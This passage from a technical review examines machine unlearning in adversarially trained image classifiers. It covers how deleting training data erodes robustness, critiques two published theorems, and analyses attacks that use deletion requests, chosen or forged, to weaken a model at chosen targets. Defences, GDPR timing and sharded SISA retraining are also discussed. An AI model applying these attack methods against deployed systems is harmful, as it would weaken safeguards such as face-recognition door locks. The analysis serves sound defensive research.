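where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images, since the fitted runs used synthetic ones. Robust accuracy is about $1.26 - 0.75L$. Losing 5% of the images multiplies the middle term by $0.95^{-0.23}$, an increase of 1.2%. At 5 million images from the best generator that term is about 0.22, and the deletion costs 0.2 points.

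Applied to the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs, the same formula predicts a loss of 0.7 points. But this training set is a hundred times smaller than any used to fit the formula, which underestimates robust accuracy at this size. For a network with 53 million weights, it predicts only 21%, while Mądry and colleagues got nearly 46% under twenty-step PGD. One likely reason is that the fitted runs used almost every image once, while ordinary training goes through the photographs many times.

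In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried to make adversarial training faster by leaving out data. They trained on single-step attacks and tested with AutoAttack, averaging 30 runs. Robust accuracy was 44.6% with all the images, 39.6% after they removed a random 20% early in training, and 33.5% after they removed 60%. If the loss grows linearly up to the 20% result, deleting 5% of the data would lower robust accuracy by about 1.2 points.

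| Basis of the estimate | 2% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points per doubling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fitted formula, 5 million images | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fitted formula, 50,000 images | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Pruning experiment, interpolated | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

All figures are points of robust accuracy for random deletions. The last row is probably too high because the models seem undertrained. Kaufmann and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so smaller training sets also meant fewer weight updates, and clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points when they removed 20% of the data. Prach and Lampert avoided this by adding passes as they removed data. An owner who retrains on 95% of the data can do the same by training for 105 epochs instead of 100.

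These estimates help explain the result the last section left open. If Zhao and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 network had 50% robust accuracy, deleting 10% of the images lowered it by at least about 7.5 points. Missing data should account for at most 2.5 points, so the first-order update probably caused most of the drop.

### Thinner cover around a test image

Adversarial training makes a network's predictions stable around its training images, which also benefits test images near them. Deleting training images can therefore have a large effect on a few nearby test images without much change in the average over the whole test set.

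Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this without deleting any data. They used a neural network's internal representations of images to measure the average distance from each test image to its nearest training images. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, test images further from the training data tended to be easier to attack. The correlation was similar whether or not the network used to measure distance was adversarially trained.

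Unusual images could be harder to defend for reasons other than their distance from the training data. A second experiment in the same paper partly addresses this possibility. Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the contrast and background of digit images, which moved them away from the training data. The models still classified the altered digits almost as accurately as before, but attacks on these digits succeeded easily.

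Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern after a deletion. They chose test images whose classification an attack could change on an ordinary network but not on the adversarially trained one. After a first-order deletion, some of these images became vulnerable. They typically lay in sparser regions of the model's representation space than those that stayed robust, whether the comparison used 50 neighbours or 200.

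Their measure of sparseness has two parts. The first depends on how the distances to the neighbours compare with the distance to the furthest neighbour, and the second is the average squared distance. If the distances to the four nearest neighbours double from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 2, 4, 6 and 8, the first part stays the same but the average squared distance rises from 7.5 to 30, so only the second part reflects that the whole neighbourhood has become emptier.

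Missing neighbours may not have caused the new failures. The distances were measured in the unlearned model's representation, which changed when the deletion step updated the weights. That update can move a test image further from its neighbours even if no deleted image was near it. Measuring the distances in the original model's representation, with the deleted images removed, would separate the effect of missing neighbours from the effect of the update.

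A random deletion should barely thin the cover of training images around a test image. Suppose the representations near the test image vary in about ten independent directions, so that the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows as $r^{10}$. After 5% of the training images are deleted, the distance needed to find the same number of neighbours is only $0.95^{-1/10} \approx 1.005$ times as large. A deletion that takes most of its images from one small region should thin the cover there much more, and the attack that Zhao and colleagues built on this idea deletes images in this way.

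### Two theorems about density and sample size

Zhao and colleagues support their account with two theorems. One concerns $n$ training points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions. It claims that the expected number of points within a squared distance $q$ of a point $\tilde x$ is at least

$$n\left[1-\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\left(q-\|\mu-\tilde x\|^2\right)^2}\right].$$

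The theorem is false as stated. In one dimension, with $\sigma=1$, $\tilde x$ at a distance of 9 from the mean, and $q=100$, the formula gives a share of at least 99.7% of the points, but the true share is 84%.

The main mistake is in how the proof splits a squared distance. The correct expansion is

$$\|x_i-\tilde x\|^2=\|x_i-\mu\|^2+\|\mu-\tilde x\|^2+2(x_i-\mu)\cdot(\mu-\tilde x),$$

and the proof leaves out the last term. That term is positive whenever $x_i$ lies on the far side of the mean from $\tilde x$. With $q=1$, an offset of 0.99 and $\sigma=0.05$, the probability that a point falls within range is about 0.58, while the proof puts it at 0.99 or more at this step. A later step also confuses a length with its square. As a result, simply measuring everything in smaller units would push the bound towards all $n$ points.

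Both mistakes are easy to repair. If $\sqrt q > \|\mu-\tilde x\|$, the triangle inequality and Markov's inequality give a valid bound with denominator $(\sqrt q-\|\mu-\tilde x\|)^2$. The repaired theorem still adds little. If each training point lands near $\tilde x$ with probability $p$, the expected number there is $np$, whatever the distribution, so removing a random 5% of the points removes 5% of the neighbours on average. The theorem doesn't connect this loss to how easily an attack succeeds.

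The other theorem adapts the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues to compare a larger training set with a smaller one. It concludes that the smaller set gives a robust error at least as high, with high probability. Its conditions are

$$n_1\ge c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_2\le\frac{\epsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}.$$

Since $\sigma^2$ is at most of order $\sqrt d$, the larger set must exceed the smaller by a factor of order $\log d$. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072 and $\log d$ is about 8, so, ignoring constants, the theorem covers deleting about seven eighths of the data. It does not cover deleting 5%, which changes the size by a factor of only 1.05.

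### Deletion steps that follow the wrong loss

A deletion method can reduce robustness even if the deleted data contributed little to it. Adversarial training leaves a network's weights near a minimum of the adversarial loss, which is usually not a minimum of the ordinary loss. If the deletion method updates the weights on unperturbed images, it moves them away from the adversarial minimum.

In a linear classifier, an attacker can lower the score for the correct class by up to $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, as in the Gaussian example. If a feature points towards the correct class by $\mu_j$ on average, giving it a positive weight $w_j$ raises the average score by $w_j\mu_j$ but lets the attacker lower the score by an additional $\epsilon w_j$. Adversarial training therefore tends to leave the feature unused if $\mu_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, while ordinary training uses it whenever $\mu_j$ is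 above zero.

Suppose the attacker's budget is 0.03, there are 1,000 weak features with $\mu_j=0.01$, and the robust classifier ignores them all. Its average score under attack is 1.5. Fine-tuning on clean images then gives each weak feature a weight of 0.1. The clean score rises by $1{,}000\times0.1\times0.01=1$, so the classifier seems to have improved. But the attacker can now lower the score by an additional $1{,}000\times0.1\times0.03=3$, so the average score under attack falls to $-0.5$. The faint directions that Prach and Lampert measured in CIFAR-10 are features of this kind.

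A first-order update on clean images causes a related error in the opposite direction. It raises the ordinary loss on the forget set, which pushes the weights of the weak features below zero. Weights of $-0.1$ would reduce the margin by 1 on clean inputs and by 3 more under attack. If the forget set is random, the retained images contain the same weak features, so the update raises their loss too. Using perturbed images removes only part of the error, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, models still lost robustness under the three older methods that used such images.

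Prach and Lampert trained one network design from scratch on CIFAR-10 and reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy, depending only on the loss function. Fine-tuning a robust network on clean images for long enough should therefore push its robust accuracy towards that of an ordinary network, which is near zero.

A short deletion step is dangerous only if this happens quickly, and the evidence on speed is indirect. The drops in robustness that Zhao and colleagues found are too large for missing data to explain, which is consistent with the update itself doing harm. But an update on the right loss function with too large a step size could have done the same damage. Tran and Woo's results from continued training don't settle the question either, because their networks were not robust to begin with.

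A control run with an empty forget set would show whether fine-tuning alone reduces robustness. One would fine-tune a robust network on its complete original training set, using clean images, and measure robust accuracy after every epoch. Because no data is removed, any fall must come from the fine-tuning. Repeating the run with perturbed images would show how much of the fall comes from the choice of loss and how much from further training itself. None of the deletion studies discussed so far reports this control.

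### When a deletion might help

Some training images may lower robust accuracy, so removing them could raise it. For example, an ordinary network can learn a photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog" as an isolated exception and still classify very similar images as cats. Adversarial training pushes the network to answer "dog" for every image within the perturbation budget around that photograph, which may distort the decision boundary for correctly labelled cats nearby.

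The attack can also change a good training image so much that its label no longer clearly fits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* shows a picture of a horse that looks like a cross between a horse and a dog after ten steps of PGD at the usual budget, but the network is still trained to label it a horse. In the same study, three people and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best model got wrong, and the researchers judged that 727 of them had lost their original meaning. They suggest removing such images from training as well, but did not measure how that would affect robustness.

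In theory, deleting data could also help. Prach and Lampert cite a result by Min, Chen and Karbasi that, for Gaussian data, more training examples can make a robust linear classifier worse.

In practice, the gains have been hard to find. Kaufmann and colleagues expected high-loss images to include many mislabelled ones and low-loss images to be largely redundant. On CIFAR-10, removing the high-loss images mainly reduced clean accuracy, while robust accuracy changed only slightly and did not rise. Removing the low-loss images severely reduced both, so they were evidently not redundant. When the researchers removed 60% of the data, half from each end of the loss ranking, robust accuracy was 25.3%, compared with 33.5% when they removed images at random.

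On MNIST, reported robust accuracy rose from 70.05% to 70.11% when the same rule removed 60% of the data. The standard deviation between runs was more than 7 points, so with 30 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points and the 0.06-point increase is noise. Robust accuracy still held up with only 40% of the data, which fits the finding that black-and-white digits are an easy case.

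Overfitting can produce an apparent gain as well. In long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images can peak and then decline while it keeps rising on the training images. This is called robust overfitting. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of test images. This gap shows how much the network had overfitted, but not whether stopping earlier would have helped.

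If the original model trained past its peak robustness, a retrained model that stops at the right time may be more robust despite having less data. The improvement would come from the stopping time, so the owner could have achieved it without deleting anything. Deletion methods that continue training risk reducing robustness, even when they use perturbed images, because they add epochs to a model that may already have had too many.

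Deletion requests from real people are not random samples, so the estimates in the table may be too high or too low. Kaufmann and colleagues' results suggest that losing typical, easily learned images reduces robustness more than losing unusual ones. Before retraining, an owner could compare the adversarial loss of the forget set with that of the rest of the training data. This requires a copy of the network from early in training, because a finished network may fit nearly all its training images and so have a low loss on all of them.

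## Deletion requests chosen to weaken the model

Someone entitled to have their data deleted can choose which data to remove so that the deletion weakens the model. Suppose a face recogniser unlocks an office door, and adversarial training stops it from mistaking a slightly altered picture of a stranger for an employee. If the stranger and some friends own the training photographs that produce this resistance, they can request the deletion of those photographs and then try to unlock the door with an altered picture. Each request looks legitimate because the photographs are theirs and were in the training set.

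Zhao and colleagues developed an attack of this kind, the Adversarial Unlearning Attack, and tried it on adversarially trained networks. Their paper is still the main evidence on the danger of such attacks.

The attacker studied by Zhao and colleagues only selects which training data to delete, whereas in data poisoning someone plants manipulated examples before training. Training images near the target in the network's internal representation matter most, since losing them leaves the target in a sparser region. The important neighbours lie in the direction the later perturbation will push the target. Closeness in pixel values is a poor guide, since attacks succeeded only slightly more often after deleting the images nearest to the target by that measure than after random deletions.

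### Results on robust networks

Zhao and colleagues randomly chose targets from the test images that the robust network classified correctly both without an attack and under an attack with a budget of 8/255. For each target, they selected and deleted a separate set of training images, then attacked the target again with the same budget.

| Dataset | Deletion method | Deletions per target | Attack | Targets successfully attacked |
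|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | First-order update | 100 | FGSM and PGD | about 88% |
| SVHN | First-order update | 100 | CW | about 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sharded retraining | 50 | CW | about 66% |

With the first-order update, random deletions of the same size did far worse. A hundred images are only 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training set.

These percentages measure damage at chosen targets, and overall robust accuracy might hardly change. One newly vulnerable image among 10,000 test images lowers robust accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the sampling error, so an owner who checks only the average would miss the attack. But an attacker who wanted to expose 50 unrelated targets might need up to 5,000 deletions, a tenth of the training set.

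The sharded result is the most worrying in the table. Sharded retraining is exact, so an inaccurate update can't explain the damage. If the result also holds for ordinary retraining, a better deletion method would not remove the risk, because the retrained model would have the same weakness.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 66%. First, each sub-model in a sharded system learns from only part of the data, so it has few training examples near a target even before any deletions. Second, the plot of the sharded results has no curve for random deletions, and some targets would probably fail after any retraining. Suppose robust accuracy is 50% and two training runs disagree on 10% of test images, half in each direction. Then 5% of all images go from resisting the attack to failing, which is a tenth of those that resisted at first. Chance would explain some of the 66%, though probably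 not most of it.

A direct test would delete the chosen images and retrain a single robust network from scratch. Repeating this for each of 100 targets would take more than a year on one graphics processor of the time, at the speed that Shafahi and colleagues list for seven-step PGD. A faster test would delete the sets for 20 targets together, at most 4% of the data, and compare the result with a random deletion of the same size.

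Zhao and colleagues also found that targets in sparse regions of CIFAR-10 were easier to expose, but the attack worked well in dense regions too. With budgets of up to 24/255, attacks after random deletions succeeded more often, though still less often than attacks after chosen deletions.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must control the images whose deletion is most useful for the attack. Zhao and colleagues did not impose this restriction in their main tests, where a request could include any training image, but it is severe in practice. Someone who owns a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images has 500 images, but on average only one of the 100 most useful for a given target. The danger is greater when one party supplied many similar images, or when the attacker can choose a target to suit the images they own.

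Groups can also pool their requests. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, call requesters collective if they coordinate using knowledge of the whole training set, and adaptive if they react to earlier updates of the model. They give the example of a writers' guild whose members vote to withdraw all their novels together. In their image classification experiments, requests chosen by each example's estimated value to the model clearly did more damage than random ones. They measured ordinary error, so the results don't show how such requests affect robustness.

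In the main setting, the attacker also knows the original model's weights. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker without the weights, who works out the deletions and perturbations on a substitute network and then uses them against the real one. With 30 deletions, the success rate of FGSM rose from 63% to 92% on one ImageNet network and from 61% to 96% on another. But these networks had no adversarial training, and attacks already succeeded on most targets before any deletion, so the experiment provides little evidence about robust models with secret weights.

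Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) point out in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* that a large system would process hostile deletion requests together with honest ones, which could strengthen the attack or spoil it. They did not test which happens.

The risk seems real for a model with published weights whose training images came in large, similar batches from a few contributors. It looks much smaller for a closed model with thousands of contributors who each supplied a few images, unless many of them cooperate.

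### Checking that the data is genuine

None of the published defence tests discussed below used adversarially trained models. Zhao and colleagues left defences to future work.

The obvious precaution is to verify that the requested data was in the training set. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks without this check on ordinary networks, using three deletion methods based on gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. The attacker requested deletion of altered copies of 10 to 100 training images. With full access to the model, the attacker could reduce test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network kept about 87% or 88% accuracy after honest requests.

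The figures for an attacker without access to the weights are less clear. The paper's summary gives a test accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10, but the largest drop in its results table is 38 points, which would leave accuracy at about 50%.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model whose weights are the sum of all training images, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. Subtracting a genuine image gives exactly the weights that retraining would give. A forged copy can contain a little extra in the direction of the weights themselves, so subtracting it removes too much. With $n$ images of length about 1, the weights have length about $\sqrt n$. If each forged copy differs from its original by $\epsilon$, slightly more than $\sqrt n/\epsilon$ requests reverse the model's answers on the data that stays. For 100 images and $\epsilon=0.5$, that is just over 20 requests. (The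 result requires images with far more pixels than there are training examples.)

Detecting forgeries is hard because honest people may not have the exact file that the owner used. An app may have recompressed their photograph, for example, so the check must tolerate small differences. Huang and colleagues tried six ways to compare a submitted image with the stored data: four image hashes, a learned measure of visual similarity and plain pixel distance. They evaluated each by AUROC, the probability that a forged request scores as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

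Most of the methods scored above 0.7 when the attacker altered the images freely, but most scores fell well below 0.5 when the alterations were kept small. The forgeries were then closer to the stored originals than legitimate, recompressed copies were.

Huang and colleagues propose a better protocol, in which the model owner uses the submitted image only to search the training set, then deletes the closest stored match. A forged image therefore never reaches the deletion method. This requires keeping the training images, but an owner who might have to retrain needs them anyway.

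The protocol doesn't stop Zhao and colleagues' attack, which uses only genuine training images. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary networks. They drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training images and deleted each set by gradient ascent. A normal set left an error of 3.8% on the retained data, but the worst left 30.9%. With exact unlearning, the choice of images mattered slightly more for larger forget sets. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), which studies deletion requests that activate a hidden fault planted during training, also notes that filtering helps little when all the requested data is legitimate.

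*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence against requests that change training images instead of deleting them, for instance under the pretext of correcting noise. The defence uses gradients to find changed images that may be harmful, then unlearns those as well. In sharded networks, this cut the attack's success rate from 52.5–97.5% to at most 5%. But the defence has to examine the changed images after the update. It would need another way to find the damage from a complete deletion, which leaves no such images in the training set.

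### Looking for clusters

An owner can look for requests that take many images from one small region. A batch of 100 random deletions from CIFAR-10 will include, on average, 0.4 of the 200 training images nearest to any given test image. The probability that it includes eight or more is about one in 90 million. Across all 10,000 test images, random requests would produce such a cluster about once in 9,000 batches. An attacker who takes only ten of their 100 images from the 200 nearest to the target would exceed this threshold of eight.

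The distances should come from the network's representation, because deletions chosen by pixel distance were a weak attack in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The count also has to include earlier batches, or an attacker could evade the limit by spreading the requests over several months. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit against the attack.

Honest requests also cluster, which is the main difficulty. One person's photographs resemble each other, and a group such as the writers' guild may have good reasons to request deletion together. A cluster is therefore a reason to test the model more carefully, but it isn't evidence of bad intent.

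### Testing sensitive inputs after each batch

Since average robust accuracy can hide the damage, the owner needs to test individual inputs. For a face recogniser, these might include pictures of people who have tried to get in without permission. For each input, the owner can estimate the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, before and after the deletion.

The model will get weaker on some inputs by chance, so the owner can compare the requested deletion with deletions of 20 random forget sets of the same size, each starting from the original model. If the requests are harmless, an input will do worse after the requested deletion than after all 20 random ones about once in 21 cases. With 200 sensitive inputs, that means nine or ten false alarms per batch, so the owner would need to check each alarm against more random sets before acting on it. The procedure is practical with a first-order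 update but not with 20 full retrainings.

A fixed list also misses targets the owner didn't think of. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes later work on hostile deletion requests that don't need a target chosen in advance. But the owner does know which images will be deleted, so if harmful deletions lie close to their target, the test images closest to the forget set are the ones to attack first.

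If a system relies on the model's confidence, that confidence needs testing as well as the predicted labels. The attack in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses deletions chosen to distort the model's uncertainty estimates while leaving its predicted labels unchanged. If the recogniser sends only doubtful cases to a guard, the guard would not see a mistake made with high confidence.

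### Replacing the deleted images

Jasiorski and colleagues repair the model after a deletion, a step they call healing. The owner holds back some data from the original training. When a deletion request arrives, the owner deletes the image, finds the most similar one in the reserve, and fine-tunes the model on the retained data plus this "twin".

They tested this on ordinary networks, using 70% of the data for training and 30% as the reserve. They deleted 25 images of one class with two approximate methods, then fine-tuned with or without twins. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the best of the five fine-tuning variants in each case:

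| Stage | Fisher unlearning | Influence unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| After deletion | 66.8% | 80.3% |
| After one epoch of healing | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| After three epochs of healing | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Retrained model | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The recovery is impressive, but the twins probably contribute little to it. The best three-epoch result for influence unlearning came from training on the retained data alone. In a harder test on handwritten digits, five epochs with twins reached 98.9% after Fisher unlearning, compared with 98.5% with random replacements. After influence unlearning, the random replacements did better, at 92.7% against 87.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from further training, which repairs the damage from crude deletion methods.

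The idea suits Zhao and colleagues' attack fairly well, since a twin could refill the region that the attacker emptied. For a robust model, the fine-tuning would have to use perturbed images. At 5 points of robust accuracy per doubling of the data, holding back 30% for the reserve would lower robust accuracy by about 2.6 points before anyone had requested a deletion. Holding back 1% would lower it by less than 0.1 points but offer fewer close matches.

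Twins can also defeat the purpose of the request. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge that training on a similar image restores some properties of the deleted one to the model. If the twin is another photograph of the same person, the model may still recognise someone who asked to be forgotten. The owner should use only photographs of other people as replacements, and check the deletion again after healing.

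### Refusal, delay and the right to erasure

Refusing a suspicious request is hard to justify. The right to erasure belongs to the person whose data it is, and a harmful request can look exactly like an honest one. Article 12 of the GDPR lets the model's owner refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but the owner must demonstrate that they are. A statistical cluster or a few newly vulnerable inputs would be weak evidence of that, especially if the requester really is in the photographs.

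A short delay is easier to justify. Under Article 12, the owner has one month to act, and up to two more for complex or numerous requests, which leaves time to collect a batch and test the result. Batching also prevents an attacker from seeing the effect of one deletion before requesting the next.

Honest people also lose the chance to see how deletions change the model and respond. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a man who sees that a model doesn't reproduce his personal information and so requests nothing. The company then deletes everyone else's data in one batch and publishes the weights of a model that does reproduce his information. He would have requested deletion if he had seen this earlier, so an owner who publishes weights should allow another round of requests between the first batch and the release. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove a related danger in *Protecting the Undeleted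 in Machine Unlearning*. For certain computations, someone who controls very few data points can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions, even with perfect retraining.

If the tests find a new weak spot, the owner can still delete the data and protect the affected inputs another way. The office could have a guard check anyone whose picture falls in the weak spot while the owner collects replacement images from other people and adversarially trains the model on them.

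## Retraining from scratch or in shards

Exact deletion methods retrain without the deleted data, so no trace of it remains in the weights. The owner can retrain the whole model or, if it was built in separate parts, only the parts that learned from the data.

### When full retraining is affordable

Full adversarial retraining is feasible for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, although Liu and colleagues call such retraining prohibitive. They retrained models for comparison, and *AMUN* compares its unlearned ResNet-18 networks with others retrained from scratch using TRADES. At the speed that Shafahi and colleagues list for seven-step PGD, one retraining takes 3.8 days on one graphics processor.

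Batching deletion requests reduces the computing needed for each one, since removing five thousand images in a single retraining takes about as much computing as removing one image. If the GDPR's one-month limit applies to the model as well as to the stored files, the interval between retrainings plus the training time must stay under a month, because a request that arrives just after a retraining has started must wait for the next one to finish. Retraining every three weeks leaves about five days for testing. That means 17 retrainings a year, which take 65 days of computing and leave the processor idle more than 80% of the time. But people's data stays in the working model until a retraining without it finishes. At the scale of ImageNet, 17 retrainings a year would take far more computing.

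Faster adversarial training further reduces the computation needed for retraining. With Shafahi and colleagues' own method, each retraining would take about 13 hours. The method always computes perturbations using the weights from one step earlier, though this did no visible harm in their CIFAR-10 test. Single-step training is riskier because it can leave a network vulnerable to PGD, so an owner who retrains this way should at least test the model against a multi-step attack before releasing it.

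Switching to a faster training method also makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the original model used seven-step PGD and its replacement used one step, a fall in robust accuracy could come from the deletion or from the new training procedure.

### How SISA works

SISA stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Machine Unlearning*, which shares its title with Xu and colleagues' later survey. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, ten shards and five slices per shard, it works like this:

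1. The owner splits the images at random into ten shards of 5,000, with each image in exactly one shard.
2. The owner divides each shard into five slices of 1,000.
3. A separate model learns from each shard. It trains on slice 1 alone, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. The owner saves a checkpoint of its weights before adding each slice.
4. To classify a new image, all ten models predict a label and the majority wins. Alternatively, the owner averages their probabilities and picks the highest.
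5. When someone asks for an image to be deleted, the owner finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint from before that slice, and repeats the training from there without the image.

If the image was in slice 4 of shard 7, the owner loads the weights that shard 7's model had after training on slices 1 to 3. The deletion is exact because neither those weights nor the other nine models ever depended on the image.

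Slicing needs more passes through the data, because the early passes are shorter. Bourtoule and colleagues give the total as $2R/(R+1)$ times the usual number for $R$ slices. If a model would normally train for 90 passes, five slices require 150, with 30 at each stage. The total computation is the same, but the model trains on slice 1 in all 150 passes and on slice 5 in only 30.

Bourtoule and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy from this schedule in ordinary networks. It might do more harm in adversarial training, since long training on few images encourages robust overfitting. An owner could train without slices and lose only a modest speed-up. With $R$ slices, retraining after a single deletion takes an expected $2/3 + 1/(3R)$ of the shard's full training, or 73% with five slices. The average speed-up never exceeds a factor of 1.5, however many slices there are.

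### One deletion and twenty

Training ten shard models with the usual number of passes takes about as much compute as training one model on all the data. A single deletion affects one shard, so retraining that shard's model takes a tenth of the compute of full retraining.

Several random deletions soon reach most of the shards. The chance that a given shard escapes all $K$ deletions is $(1-1/S)^K$, where $S$ is the number of shards. With ten shards and 20 deletions this is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, so on average the requests reach 8.8 of the ten shards. Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected number of images to retrain on, for a training set of $N$, as

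$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)-K.$$

The table applies this to CIFAR-10, without slicing. The times assume seven-step PGD at Shafahi and colleagues' speed.

| Procedure | Images to retrain on, 1 deletion | Time | Images to retrain on, 20 deletions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, one batch | 49,999 | 3.8 days | 49,980 | 3.8 days |
| Full retraining after each request | 49,999 | 3.8 days | about 1,000,000 | 75 days |
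| Ten shards, one batch | 4,999 | 9 hours | about 43,900 | 3.3 days |
| Ten shards after each request | 4,999 | 9 hours | about 100,000 | 7.5 days |

Retraining the affected shards for twenty deletion requests in one batch takes only 12% less compute than full retraining. Handling the requests one by one takes twice as much compute as a single full retraining, so sharding and batching are partial substitutes. Slicing saves little more in the batch, because a shard with two deletions must restart from the earlier of the two affected slices. With five slices, restarting there saves 13% of the shard's training on average.

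Bourtoule and colleagues estimate that SISA offers no real gain over retraining from scratch beyond about three deletion requests per shard. With ten shards, that is 30 images, or 0.06% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Studies of robustness after deletion typically remove 2% to 10%, which would affect every shard. SISA is meant for large datasets with rare requests, and Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that real requests concern roughly one data point in a million.

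If someone asks for their 25 photographs to be removed from the training set, random sharding will have scattered them over nine of the ten shards, so nine models need retraining. Putting all the photographs in one shard means retraining only one model, but in a face recogniser that identifies employees, the other nine models would have been trained without this employee and would outvote the one that wasn't. Grouping by person makes more sense when the label isn't the person's identity, for instance when the model only has to distinguish a live face from a printed picture.

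### Does SISA suit adversarial training?

Liu and colleagues argue that SISA can't be applied to adversarial training. SISA requires shards that can be updated independently, and they say the two-level structure of adversarial training prevents this because the weights and the perturbations depend on each other. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless applied SISA to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

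Zhao and colleagues are right that it can be done, and the formula that Liu and colleagues use for the perturbation shows why. For shard $k$, with its own weights $\theta_k$, the worst perturbation of image $i$ is

$$\delta_i(\theta_k)=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta_k,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The right-hand side contains only one image, its label and the weights of one model. The objective for shard $k$ is the average of these worst losses over its own 5,000 images, so the owner can minimise it on a computer without access to the other 45,000.

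The dependence that Liu and colleagues describe exists only within each shard. Deleting an image changes the weights of its shard's model, which changes the worst perturbation of every other image in that shard. This is a problem for methods that adjust the trained weights with a formula, but retraining avoids it by recomputing all the perturbations. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) accordingly describes SISA without slicing as applicable to every machine learning model, and the full version as applicable to any model that learns incrementally.

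### What smaller training sets cost

The same introduction describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners. This is the more serious objection for a robust model, because robust learning needs a lot of data and each shard model trains on only a tenth of the training set.

Cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 5,000 is equivalent to halving it 3.3 times. At Prach and Lampert's rate of 5 points per halving, each shard model would lose about 17 points of robust accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues' pruning experiment suggests a steeper loss. Removing 60% of the images lowered robust accuracy by 11 points, which extrapolates to 28 points for each shard model. If a network trained on all the images has 45% robust accuracy, each shard model might have between 17% and 28%.

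These are long extrapolations from other kinds of training, but the pessimistic one may be more accurate because a shard model trained for the usual number of passes gets fewer weight updates, as Kaufmann and colleagues' models did. The owner can train each shard model for longer, but doubling the passes doubles the compute needed for each later deletion.

Clean accuracy gives some idea of how much the vote recovers. On simple tasks such as SVHN, Bourtoule and colleagues' ensembles stayed close to a single network with up to 20 shards, but lost more than 5 points with more. On ImageNet, where each shard has few images per class, accuracy fell by an average of 18.8 points from 76.2%. Averaging the probabilities instead of counting votes recovered only 1.7 of those points.

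Later deletions weaken a sharded model further. Jasiorski and colleagues deleted 5% to 30% of MNIST's handwritten digits from the training data of ordinary networks. Fully retrained networks lost almost no accuracy, while the sharded model's accuracy declined steadily.

Pretraining on public data did the most to reduce the accuracy loss from sharding. When Bourtoule and colleagues pretrained every shard model on ImageNet before training it on CIFAR-100, ten shards came within about 4 points of a single model's accuracy. A robust version could start from a network adversarially trained on public data, as long as nobody can demand that images be deleted from that data.

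### Attacking a vote

If the ensemble averages the ten models' probabilities, it is in effect one large network, and an attacker can target all ten models at once by using PGD to follow the gradient of the averaged output. Each step takes ten times the usual computation.

A majority vote on labels is harder to attack directly, because a tiny change to the image usually changes no votes and so gives no gradient to follow. But an attacker can get around this by running PGD on the averaged probabilities and then checking whether the majority has changed. Robustness tests should use the same attack, or the sharded model will look far more robust than it is.

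In theory, a vote among the shards' classifiers can still recover a lot of robustness. In the Gaussian example based on Schmidt and colleagues' model, a classifier trained on one example failed under attack, while one trained on 25 withstood it. If the 25 examples are split into 25 shards of one each, every classifier fails against an attack aimed at it, but averaging their scores gives exactly the robust classifier trained on all 25. The noise in one classifier's weights is independent of the noise in another's, so a perturbation aimed at one lowers another's average score of 10,000 by only about 800.

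Deep networks trained on similar photographs don't have independent weaknesses. Adversarial examples often transfer, so a perturbation computed for one network also fools another. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) defines the transfer rate from one network to another as the share of successful attacks on the first that also fool the second, counting only images that both classify correctly before the attack. If the rate is 70% and an attacker fools one of ten members, about six of the other nine also fail on average, and the vote gives the wrong answer.

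### Smoother members and LOTOS

A common way to make a single network more robust is to limit how much small changes to the input can change the output. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny did this by capping how much each layer can stretch any input. In ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, a tighter cap made each member more robust but also made attacks transfer more often between members.

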